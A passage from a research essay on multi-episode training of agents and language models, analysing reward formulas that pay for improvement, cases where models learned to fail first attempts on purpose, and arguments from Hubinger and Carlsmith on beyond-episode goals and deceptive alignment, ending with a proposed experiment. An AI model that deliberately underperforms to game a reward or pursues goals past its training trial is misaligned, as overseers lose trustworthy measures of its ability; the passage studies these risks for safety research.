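The same thing happened in a prediction task. A model predicts two random numbers that each average zero, so its best predictions are both zero. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number becomes perfectly predictable on the next step. This adds at least 0.25 to the average squared error now and later removes an error equal to the first number's variance. Models didn't learn this strategy with ordinary training, but they often did when trained using PBT with a large population.

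Krueger and colleagues propose a remedy called context swapping, which rotates learners between copies of the environment so that they don't benefit from their own earlier actions. It largely worked in these two tests but not in the news simulation described below.

### Cooperation without an outer loop

Q-learning sometimes failed the test without any meta-learning. With a discount factor of 0, it tracks the average immediate reward for each action and picks the action with the higher average, except for occasional random choices. If each action followed cooperation and defection equally often, defecting would average 0 and cooperating −0.5. But the agent usually repeats its previous action, so its cooperation mostly follows cooperation and earns 0, while its defection mostly follows defection and earns −0.5.

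In 10 of 30 runs, the agent mostly cooperated, with both estimates at about −0.07. In the other 20, it learned to defect. The failure still appeared in longer runs of 50,000 steps. However, the researchers had encouraged cooperation by starting the agent in the cooperative state with one artificial memory of a bad result from defecting. Without this kind of start, the agent always learned to defect.

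So a discount factor of zero does not guarantee short-sighted behaviour, at least when the agent can't observe what its last action changed. The result also suggests that behaviour resembling an investment in later reward may have another cause, as with the agents that Rentschler and Roberts trained without credit across episodes.

### The simulated news site

The larger experiment had ten types of user and ten types of article. At each step a user arrived, with loyal types arriving more often, and a small neural network predicted what the user would click and recommended an article. That user type's loyalty then changed in proportion to its interest in the recommended article, and its interest in that type of article rose. Krueger and colleagues ran 20 learners, each with its own copy of the site, and repeated the experiment 20 times with PBT and 20 times without. Every ten steps, PBT replaced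 the weights of the least accurate learners with those of the most accurate.

With PBT, accuracy rose faster. The mix of users and their interests also changed faster, and interests ended up further from where they began. After a few hundred steps, the site typically had only one type of user left.

A more accurate recommender might change its users more just because it shows them what they like, so Krueger and colleagues also compared learners at equal accuracy. Below 60% accuracy, PBT caused less change than ordinary training, and above 60% it caused more. They infer that only fairly strong predictors can exploit the incentive. The result supports their account, but they had built the shifts into the simulation, and it held only when loyalty changed faster than interests and the initial mix of users was roughly even. The experiment shows that an outer loop can amplify such a shift, but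 it doesn't measure how much this happens on real sites.

### The same link in RL²

| | RL² in the maze | Cooperation test with an outer loop | News site with PBT |
|---|---|---|---|
| What carries over | The agent's hidden state | The previous action, stored in the environment | Users' loyalty and interests |
| What links the rewards | The trial return | Selection, or a sum over several steps | Selection for accuracy every ten steps |
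| Why later reward rises | The agent knows the maze | The next step pays more | Users become easier to predict |
| Did the designers want the link? | Yes | No | No |

Giving up early reward for later reward only requires that something persists across episodes and that training responds to the later benefit. It doesn't require memory or exploration, since the agent in the cooperation test, unlike an RL² agent, has no memory.

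In the maze, the reset restores everything except the agent's hidden state, so early actions can help later episodes only through the agent's memory. A language-model agent that keeps its files, accounts or messages between attempts has more ways to affect later attempts. Designers who want only useful exploration would therefore have to check what their reset restores. But even a complete reset does not help if the scoring rule makes an early failure valuable.

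### Rewards for improvement

Several methods reward a model for improving between attempts. Suppose that a trial has two attempts with rewards *r*₁ and *r*₂, and that the designers add a bonus of *a* times the improvement. The total is

$$r_1+r_2+a(r_2-r_1)=(1-a)\,r_1+(1+a)\,r_2$$

When *a* is above 1, the first attempt has a negative weight. If a success is worth 1 and a failure 0, the four possible outcomes earn these totals.

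| First attempt, second attempt | *a* = 0 | *a* = 1 | *a* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure, failure | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Failure, success | 1 | 2 | 11 |
| Success, success | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Success, failure | 1 | 0 | −9 |

At *a* = 1, the first attempt is a free episode. At *a* = 10, a model that could solve the problem twice would earn 2 points by doing so and 11 by failing first and then succeeding. Failing on purpose gains no information, but it would still earn more on average if the model then succeeded more than 2/(1 + *a*) of the time, or about 18%.

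The first attempt's weight is negative because the bonus subtracts *r*₁ and no earlier bonus has added it. *MAGE* avoids this by also rewarding the first episode for its improvement over zero. Adding *a* × *r*₁ to the total above would likewise restore the first attempt's weight to 1. LaMer ends a trial at the first success and never rewards a failure in itself.

The totals also matter only if training credits the first attempt with them. If β is the cross-episode discount, the first attempt's credit is

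$$r_1+\beta\big[r_2+a(r_2-r_1)\big]=(1-\beta a)\,r_1+\beta(1+a)\,r_2$$

so failing first pays only when β*a* is greater than 1.

### How SCoRe credits its bonus

*Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) used this kind of bonus, with *a* = 10. In its method, SCoRe, a model answers a maths or coding problem, receives a message that its answer might contain an error, and answers again. The message is the same whether or not the first answer was right.

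SCoRe introduced the bonus to fix the opposite problem. Ordinary training on two attempts taught the model to give its best answer first and then leave it unchanged. SCoRe therefore trains in two stages. The first stage rewards only the second answer and uses a strong penalty to keep first answers close to the original model's. The second stage rewards both answers, adds the bonus, and weakens the penalty.

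At *a* = 10, any β above 0.1 would reward failing first. But Kumar and colleagues credit each answer only with its own immediate reward (β = 0), which removes that incentive. The bonus goes entirely to the second answer, which can't change *r*₁. The strong penalty can't remove the incentive, because it applies only before the bonus begins. They also tried β = 0.8 with *a* = 1, where the first answer's own reward still had a positive weight of 0.2, and the model again learned not to correct itself.

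With credit assigned this way, the bonus on average only makes second answers count 11 times as much, although it is described as a reward for progress. After a wrong first answer, a right second answer earns 11 points more than a wrong one. After a right first answer, the difference is also 11 (1 against −10, not counting the point for the first answer).

| Test and model | First answer right | Second answer right | Wrong, then right | Right, then wrong |
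|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, untrained | 52.6% | 41.4% | 4.6% | 15.8% |
| MATH, SCoRe without bonus | 60.0% | 62.6% | – | – |
| MATH, SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | 5.8% | 1.4% |
| HumanEval (coding), untrained | 53.7% | 56.7% | 7.9% | 4.9% |
| HumanEval (coding), SCoRe | 52.4% | 64.6% | 15.2% | 3.0% |

On MATH, the first answers improved, and the bonus made no difference to their accuracy. Accuracy also rose more from the first answer to the second, mostly because the model changed fewer right answers to wrong ones. The share of problems it answered wrong and then right rose by only 1.2 points, and it should have risen sharply if the model had learned to fail first and then recover. On HumanEval, that share nearly doubled. But first-answer accuracy there fell by only 1.3 points, or two of the 164 problems, so the model must have made most of the extra corrections on problems it would have failed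 at first anyway.

### Progress within a single answer

Qu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Test-Time Compute via Meta Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*, apply the idea of progress to one long chain of reasoning. They divide the reasoning into blocks, which they call episodes, at words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively". Nothing resets between blocks, so these are episodes only by analogy. To measure progress, they cut the reasoning off after a block, make the model answer at once, and estimate its chance *J* of being right. The bonus for block *j* is

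$$J_j-J_{j-1}$$

A block can earn the bonus even if the idea tried in it fails, as long as the attempt makes a correct answer more likely.

Unlike SCoRe's bonus, this one covers every block, including the first. A block that lowers the chance of success by 0.3 loses 0.3, and a later block that repairs the damage only gains 0.3 back. Over a whole chain, the bonuses add up to the final chance of success minus the chance before any reasoning. A model could in principle raise that total by becoming worse at answering without reasoning, but training doesn't reward this, because the objective takes the text before each block from an earlier version of the model and credits only the new block. In the reinforcement-learning version, the competing continuations also start from the same text, so a bad start can't make one look better than another.

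The measured gains are modest. One model with 1.5 billion weights averaged 54.5% on five maths benchmarks before further training, 55.0% after training on final answers alone and 55.9% with the progress bonus. For another model, the figures were 44.9%, 46.0% and 47.1%.

In RL², the trial return credits an early episode with its contribution to later ones as well as its own reward. Qu and colleagues' description of RL² as pure exploitation because it rewards every episode is therefore misleading. Their own bonus rewards useful exploration immediately, so the model does not have to give up early reward to explore.

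### Models that learned to fail first

Researchers have reported this failure at least twice in language models. In *Self-Correcting Code Generation Using Small Language Models* (2025), small models write a program and then revise it. The reward for the pair is

$$(r_2-r_1)+\gamma\,r_1=r_2-(1-\gamma)\,r_1$$

where γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ at 0, training increased the difference between the two rewards, "often by deliberately decreasing" the first. The researchers therefore chose 0.5. By this formula, however, the first attempt still has a weight of −0.5. Two successes earn 0.5 and a failure followed by a success earns 1, so a model that could succeed twice would still gain by failing first if it then succeeded more than half the time. The incentive is weaker at 0.5, but it hasn't gone.

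The word "deliberately" is probably too strong here. Lower first rewards show only that training favoured worse first attempts. Showing that the model knew a good answer and withheld it would require evidence such as a correct solution in its reasoning followed by a wrong program.

The second report is in *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back* (Abbasloo and Cheng, 2026), which trains a model to answer a question, argue against its own answer, judge that argument and then give a final answer. The training is meant to make the model give up correct answers less easily. Because it rewards correcting a flawed first answer, the model can get more reward by giving a worse first answer and then fixing it. Abbasloo and Cheng write that this exploit "has been observed in this codebase", but give no figures for how often or how strongly it occurred.

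Their published reward shows how the weights can remove the incentive even when training credits the whole exchange together. A right first answer earns 1 point, a right verdict on the objection earns 0.4, and a right final answer earns 1, or 2 if both the first answer and the objection were wrong. A model that is right throughout therefore earns 2.4. A model that fails first can at best equal that, and it must find a right answer that neither earlier turn contained. The trained models did this only about 4% of the time in the researchers' main test.

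Abbasloo and Cheng check for the exploit by tracking first-answer accuracy. With their method, this accuracy rose from 53.3% to 55.6% for Qwen3-8B and from 27.0% to 36.9% for Gemma-2 9B. This rules out a large overall drop, but a model could still underperform on some first answers while improving on others.

They also leave the turn in which the model argues against itself out of the updates, because rewarding that turn could teach the model to raise weak objections that are easy to answer. No published case appears to show a language model learning to make its later attempts easier, either in this way or by altering an environment that persists between attempts.

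Abbasloo and Cheng also trained the same two models with SCoRe, using *a* = 10. First answers from Qwen3-8B improved to 55.3%. Those from Gemma-2 9B reached 32.9%, above the untrained model but below the roughly 37% that every other training method achieved, and the results varied much more between runs. The bonus could have limited the improvement in first answers if training credited them with it. The rewards are described as "per turn, with no discounting across turns", which doesn't settle whether it did. SCoRe also spent half of its training keeping first answers close to the untrained model's, which could produce the same shortfall. Repeating the Gemma runs with the bonus set to zero would separate the two explanations, because the bonus could not be the cause if first answers still reached only about 33%.

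## Whether language-model agents carry the habit to new tasks

Suppose a company trains a shopping agent as LaMer does, with up to three attempts at each purchase. It then gives the agent office work, where every job differs from the last and the agent keeps notes between jobs. The agent could carry over at least three things from its training: a skill, a policy or a goal.

### A skill, a policy or a goal

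The mildest possibility is that the agent has become better at exploring. It would identify missing information, choose informative actions and use the results, but only when this helps with its assigned task.

The agent could also have learned a policy of accepting early losses when a situation looks like a series of attempts at one task. This policy may have no effect in other situations, or may lead the agent to accept early losses by mistake in situations that merely look like such a series.

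The agent could instead have acquired a goal that includes reward in later episodes. It would then give up reward now for any large enough gain later, even if that required methods it never practised in training. The goal could cover only the current trial or also everything after it.

In the maze, all three would lead the agent to look into the side passage if it knew that several attempts remained and that their total reward counted. The agent's behavior can differ between the three if it has one attempt left and must then process invoices. An agent with only the skill heads for the target. An agent with the policy does the same if it has learned to take account of the remaining attempts, but otherwise it may inspect the passage out of habit. An agent with an open-ended goal also ignores the passage, because finding a shortcut wouldn't help it process invoices. But it would spend ten of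 its steps in the maze sorting the invoices if it could and if this would save enough work later.

### Agents that reuse experience without a reward for investing in it

Many language-model agents now learn across successive tasks by keeping records of earlier ones. This alone gives them no cross-episode incentive, since an agent can use those records without ever having been rewarded for giving up early reward to get more later.

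In *LifelongAgentBench*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) test models on long sequences of database, operating-system and knowledge-graph tasks. They write the objective as the sum of rewards over all tasks, which looks like a trial return, but they don't train the models on it. Instead, they put recent successful attempts into the prompt. With Llama-3.1-8B, success on database tasks rose from 19% with no earlier attempts in the prompt to 78% with 64. On operating-system tasks, it peaked at 50%, then fell to 44%. Because the prompt includes only successes, a failed attempt that revealed something useful would not help the model with the next task.

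Wei, Sachdeva and colleagues (2025), in *Evo-Memory*, test existing Gemini and Claude models on streams of tasks, giving them more than ten kinds of memory. One simple method retrieves similar past tasks and adds them to the prompt. It raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's average score on single-turn problems from 0.54 to 0.59, higher than several more elaborate designs. Here too, no training reward depends on later tasks.

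Training can improve this kind of learning without any such reward. In *MetaExp*, Li, Shen and colleagues (2026) built 1,000 families of five related tasks. The tasks in a family share either a set of tools or an underlying procedure, but no task's solution works for another. A teacher model worked through each family's tasks in order, writing and revising notes called skills after each task. Li and colleagues then trained a Qwen3.5 model with 122 billion weights to imitate the teacher's actions and notes.

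Li and colleagues tested the trained model on new kinds of work, starting with no notes and leaving its weights fixed. As it accumulated notes, its score rose by 8.5 points on a spreadsheet benchmark and by 14.8 on an office-automation one, but by at most 2.3 on a third benchmark. The original model's spreadsheet score fell by 2.2 points under the same procedure. Because each change is measured from the model's own score without notes, these results are good evidence that skill at using experience can transfer. They are not evidence that the model learned to give up early reward, because Li and colleagues kept only records in which the teacher completed the task, which left no informative failures in the data for the model to copy.

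### Rewards that reach the note-taker

Other methods do pass reward back from later tasks, but often to a component that doesn't perform the tasks. Ouyang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *SkillOS*, use one model to act and another, the curator, to edit a shared collection of skills after each task. They train only the curator. For a group of *n* related tasks, the main part of its reward is

$$r_{\text{task}}=\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=2}^{n}\mathbb{1}[\text{task } i \text{ succeeds}]$$

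The sum leaves out the first task because the collection is still empty then. Smaller rewards encourage valid edits, useful content and brevity. Qwen3-8B completed 47.9% of ALFWorld's household tasks without memory, 53.1% with an untrained curator and 61.2% with a trained one.

The curator has an incentive that spans episodes, so it could, in principle, store an untested procedure that lowers success on the second task if the result helps it write better skills for later tasks. The acting model has no such incentive because its weights never change. *EASE* (2026) also rewards a curator for results from the second task onward and varies the frozen model that the curator serves.

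*MemQ* (2026) assigns credit to the memories themselves. When a memory helps with a task, *MemQ* also credits the older memories that contributed to that memory. *Just-in-Time Memory* (2026) removes the delay between writing a note and using it by preparing notes when a task needs them instead of when the experience occurs. The note-taker gets its reward on the same task, so training does not reward it for helping with later ones.

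Wang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Self-Improving Agent with Skill Library*, do train the acting model. Their method, SAGE, gives an agent two similar tasks in a row. The agent can solve the first by writing a small program and saving it for the second. The first task's reward is

$$R^1=r^1+\mathbb{1}[r^1=1]\;\mathbb{1}[r^2=1]\;\mathbb{1}[\text{task 2 uses a skill from task 1}]$$

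A failed first task gets no bonus, so the agent gains nothing by failing first, unlike a model trained with a large bonus for improvement. But the bonus can still favour a riskier first attempt. Suppose a direct solution works 80% of the time and leaves nothing reusable, while a reusable program works 60% of the time and is successfully reused in 60% of those cases. The direct solution earns 0.8 on average and the program earns 0.6 × (1 + 0.6) = 0.96, so the reward favours writing the program even though it lowers the chance of success on the first task.

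On AppWorld, a set of tasks that involve operating simulated apps, SAGE completed all three tasks in 60.7% of scenarios, compared with 51.8% for ordinary training without a skill library. SAGE also completed more of the individual tasks, 72.0% compared with 69.2%. These results don't show whether the agent accepted more risk on first tasks.

### Training the acting model on a stream of tasks

Chen, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Connect the Dots*, come closest to RL² with changing tasks. Their agent solves a task, updates a written hint about the environment and moves on to a different task in the same environment. The return for each task is the average of its own reward and all later rewards. In a series of four, the first task's return is

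$$\tfrac14\,(r_1+r_2+r_3+r_4)$$

so losing *c* points on the first task is worthwhile if it gains more than *c*/3 on each of the others.

One environment is a frozen lake where the buttons A, B, C and D move the agent in four directions, but which button moves it in which direction changes from one environment to the next. The agent has to discover the directions and record them. After training, Qwen3-8B's success rose from about 18% to 45% on the first task and from 28% to 76% on the fourth. The agent clearly learned to carry information forward. It is unclear whether it gave up any early reward to do so, because knowing the buttons helps on the first task too. Testing this would require comparing its first-task success with that of a model trained on single tasks, rather than with that of the untrained model.

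A model trained only on the frozen lake also improved at simulated computer-terminal work. But its later terminal tasks went no better than its earlier ones, so the improvement did not come from learning across tasks. Chen and colleagues suggest that the tasks within a stream were too loosely related. When the model repeated the same terminal task, its later attempts went better. A skill at exploring within a task, or general practice at interactive tasks, explains these results better than a disposition to invest in later tasks.

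They then trained a larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, on three simulated science and engineering problems. In one, the agent repeatedly crosses the same grid between different points. Each square has a fixed but unknown cost, and each route reveals the costs of nearby squares. A higher-cost route through unfamiliar squares could improve later routes, as the detour does in the maze. Before training, the model did worse on later routes than on the first, apparently because the revealed costs and its own hints confused it. After training, it did better on later routes than on the first. Researchers would have to compare its first routes with those of a single-task agent to find out whether it also learned to take higher-cost first routes.

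### First-task scores in LatentGym

*LatentGym* (Mittal, Castellani and colleagues, 2026) provides that kind of comparison. It gives an agent ten games in a row that share a hidden rule. In number guessing, for example, the agent is told that each target lies between 1 and 1,000, but all the targets come from the same two or three numbers. An agent that notices this can skip the usual binary search.

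Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash often failed to notice. In one published run, Claude still started the ninth game with binary search. None of these is now a leading model, so the result may not hold for current ones.

Mittal and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on each kind of game in two ways, either on single games or on the total reward from ten related games. They report the last game's reward and its percentage change from the first game's, so readers can calculate the first game's reward.

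| Game | Single-game training: first, last | Ten-game training: first, last |
|---|---|---|
| Number guessing | 0.35, 0.31 | 0.36, 0.63 |
| Mastermind | 0.62, 0.51 | 0.68, 0.70 |
| Hangman | 0.58, 0.55 | 0.62, 0.65 |
| Word ladder | 0.90, 0.88 | 0.92, 0.93 |
| Secretary | 0.70, 0.72 | 0.63, 0.78 |
| Wordle | 0.62, 0.24 | 0.55, 0.61 |

In four of the six games, the agent trained on ten-game series gave up no first-game reward on average. Its first-game reward was 0.07 lower in Secretary and Wordle. Giving up early reward is plausible in Secretary, where candidates appear one at a time and the agent must accept or reject each on the spot. By rejecting good candidates early, it would see more of the sequence and learn where the best ones tend to appear.

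However, each average covers only 150 series. If each game is either won or lost, a difference of 0.07 is little more than one standard error. The same two differences appeared when Mittal and colleagues tested the agents on hidden rules absent from training, so chance is a less likely explanation. But when they trained one model on four kinds of game together, the Secretary difference reversed, with first-game rewards of about 0.70 for ten-game training and 0.63 for single-game training. The evidence that the agents learned to give up early reward is therefore weak.

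Some of the advantage in later games may also come from the single-game agent getting worse. Its Wordle reward fell from 0.62 to 0.24 over the series, possibly because it was never trained with transcripts of earlier games in its context. A better control would train on the same ten-game series but credit each game only with its own reward.

Mittal and colleagues also tested which agent gathers better information by having one agent play the first games and another take over with the full record. In number guessing, they switched agents after two, four, six or eight games. After two games, records from the agent trained on series raised later reward by only 0.7% to 4.4% compared with records from the single-game agent. Letting the agent trained on series play the remaining games raised reward by 25% to 30%, so it was much better at using information than at collecting it early. However, any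 agent that finds the target in this game learns what it needs, which left little room for better exploration. The balance between collecting and using information differed in other games.

The improvement transferred only partly. On new hidden rules in familiar games, the agent trained on series earned 26% more on average than the single-game agent. On games absent from training, it earned 14% more than the untrained model, the only comparison Mittal and colleagues made there. In number guessing, its reward fell by 9% over the series, although its total was higher. Part of the transfer is probably general skill at text games.

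### Why a goal might extend beyond the trial

None of these results shows that an agent values later episodes. The case that one might comes mostly from theory.

Hubinger and colleagues consider the possibility that a trained network runs its own search for actions that serve some objective. Training affects that objective only through the behaviour the objective produces. Suppose that an agent trains on series of three attempts, and that after each series the system erases the agent's memory and resets everything else. Nothing the agent does can affect what happens after the third attempt, so "maximise reward in this series" and "maximise reward from now on" lead to the same actions, and training could produce either objective.

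Training across episodes may lead to goal misgeneralization, in which an agent stays competent in a new setting but pursues a goal that merely coincided with the intended one in training. An agent that had learned to seek reward across jobs would look ordinary until someone let it keep files between them. Its actions could then affect later jobs, and it might start neglecting the current job to prepare for them.

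*Scheming AIs*, by Joe Carlsmith, calls a goal "beyond-episode" if it concerns what happens after the incentivized episode, which in multi-episode training is the whole trial. An agent that gives up reward on its first attempt to get more on its third doesn't need a beyond-episode goal, because training rewards that behavior. The concern is that training on longer periods makes it easier for an agent to start planning past the end of the trial. An agent that already plans across resets has the ability to do this, and would only need a goal that isn't limited to the trial.

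Carlsmith describes two ways such goals could arise. A model might acquire them because goals have no time limit unless the model learns one. Or it might acquire them after it understands its own training, because a model with long-term goals has a reason to score well to protect them. Hubinger and colleagues treat an objective that extends past changes to the model's weights as a condition for deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training to avoid being modified.

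### Why it might not

The most direct objection is that training never rewards an agent for anything that happens after the trial, so a goal that extends further would have to be a side effect. Training would also penalise such a goal whenever it led the agent to give up reward within the trial for something afterwards. The objection is weaker if training offers few chances to make that sacrifice. If every trial ends with a complete reset, the agent never gets such a chance, and training never corrects the goal. Designers could create chances by letting something persist after some trials and not rewarding the agent for exploiting it. They would then have to check that no other part of training supplies that reward, as Krueger and colleagues' cooperation test showed.

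Agents may also learn something too narrow to carry over. The terminal results suggest that practice at learning in one environment doesn't automatically produce learning across tasks in another. LaMer's leads on unseen household chores and Lin and colleagues' result on Mastermind show that better use of repeated attempts can transfer to some new tasks, but skill at exploring would be enough to explain both. PAPRIKA's training transferred well to bandits but hardly at all to Mastermind.

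Another objection is that agents may not learn the habit at all, and so would have nothing to carry to new tasks. Norman and Clune's agents mostly did not give up early reward, and LaMer's weaker first attempts have other possible causes. This objection is weaker for pretrained language models, which can often use information from the start, but it is still a good reason to confirm that a language model has learned to sacrifice early reward before looking for the same habit on other tasks.

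On balance, the evidence supports some transfer of exploration skill. There is little evidence that a policy of accepting early losses transfers, and no experiment described here tests whether agents value later episodes for their own sake. The theoretical arguments show that ordinary multi-episode training would not rule this out, but they don't show that it is likely.

### An experiment that could tell them apart

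A simple game could distinguish the three possibilities. The agent presses one button per episode. A safe button always gives 6 points. One of ten numbered buttons gives 10 points and the other nine give nothing, and the winning number stays the same throughout the trial. An informative button gives no points but displays the winning number in plain words, so a language model can use the answer without further training.

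| Episodes left, including this one | Safe button every time | Informative button, then the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 0 |
| 2 | 12 | 10 |
| 3 | 18 | 20 |
| 5 | 30 | 40 |

Guessing a numbered button first is worse than the better of these plans in every row. The informative button is never the best choice for immediate reward, so neither a greedy agent nor a Thompson sampler would press it. Pressing it is worthwhile only when at least two more episodes follow. An agent that presses it whenever any episodes remain would make a mistake when exactly one remains, so that case can be used to tell a rough habit from weighing the loss against the gain.

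Researchers would start four groups from the same model. One would get no further training, and another would train on single episodes. The other two would train on series of one to five episodes, with the number remaining stated in the prompt, but only one of them would credit actions with reward from later episodes. Because these two groups would have the same memory, prompts and experience of long contexts, comparing them would show the effect of that credit. Each trained group would need several independent runs, since chance can determine whether training near a break-even point produces the habit.

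The tests would then use new stories, such as choosing suppliers or repairing machines, in the situations below. "Yes" means the agent presses the button that lowers its early reward.

| Situation | Exploring skill only | Policy for repeated tasks | Goal of later reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four more episodes follow; the prompt asks for the highest total | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Four more episodes follow; the prompt asks for the best result now | No | Yes | Yes |
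| Last episode; an unrelated task follows | No | Only if the policy ignores the count | No |
| Last episode; the costly button adds 10 points to the unrelated task; the prompt asks for the best result now | No | No | Yes, if the goal extends past the trial |

The last situation is the most important because the button reveals nothing about the current task and the benefit falls outside the series. Pressing it loses 6 points now and gains 10 later. Researchers should compare groups rather than judge one group's rate alone, since pretrained models may have learned from human writing that preparing for the next job is sensible. If the group with credit for later episodes presses the button more often than the group without it, multi-episode training has taught something broader than a policy for repeated tasks.

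Even this result would need repeating with other ways of helping the next task, such as leaving a file, saving time or sending a message, because the agent might just have learned to press buttons that give up reward now with a promise of more later. A negative result would also be inconclusive, because an agent could value later reward and still follow an instruction to ignore it. Some versions of the test should therefore leave out that instruction.

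LatentGym is the closest to this experiment, because it trains the same model on single games and on series of games, then tests both versions on new rules. It has no action that gives up reward only to gain information, and it does not vary how many games the model is told remain. Lange and Sprekeler varied the length of the series and found that it determined whether their agents explored, but they used small networks without language.

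*EconEvals* (2025) told Gemini 1.5 Pro that it had 100 attempts and gave it a tool for checking how many were left, to test whether the model explored too little because it expected fewer attempts. The next step would be to vary the stated number of attempts. That experiment would also need the untrained group, because a decline in exploration near the end is not by itself a sign of multi-episode training. In *Comparing Exploration-Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans*, language models on a four-armed bandit already explored more than people at the start and less towards the end.
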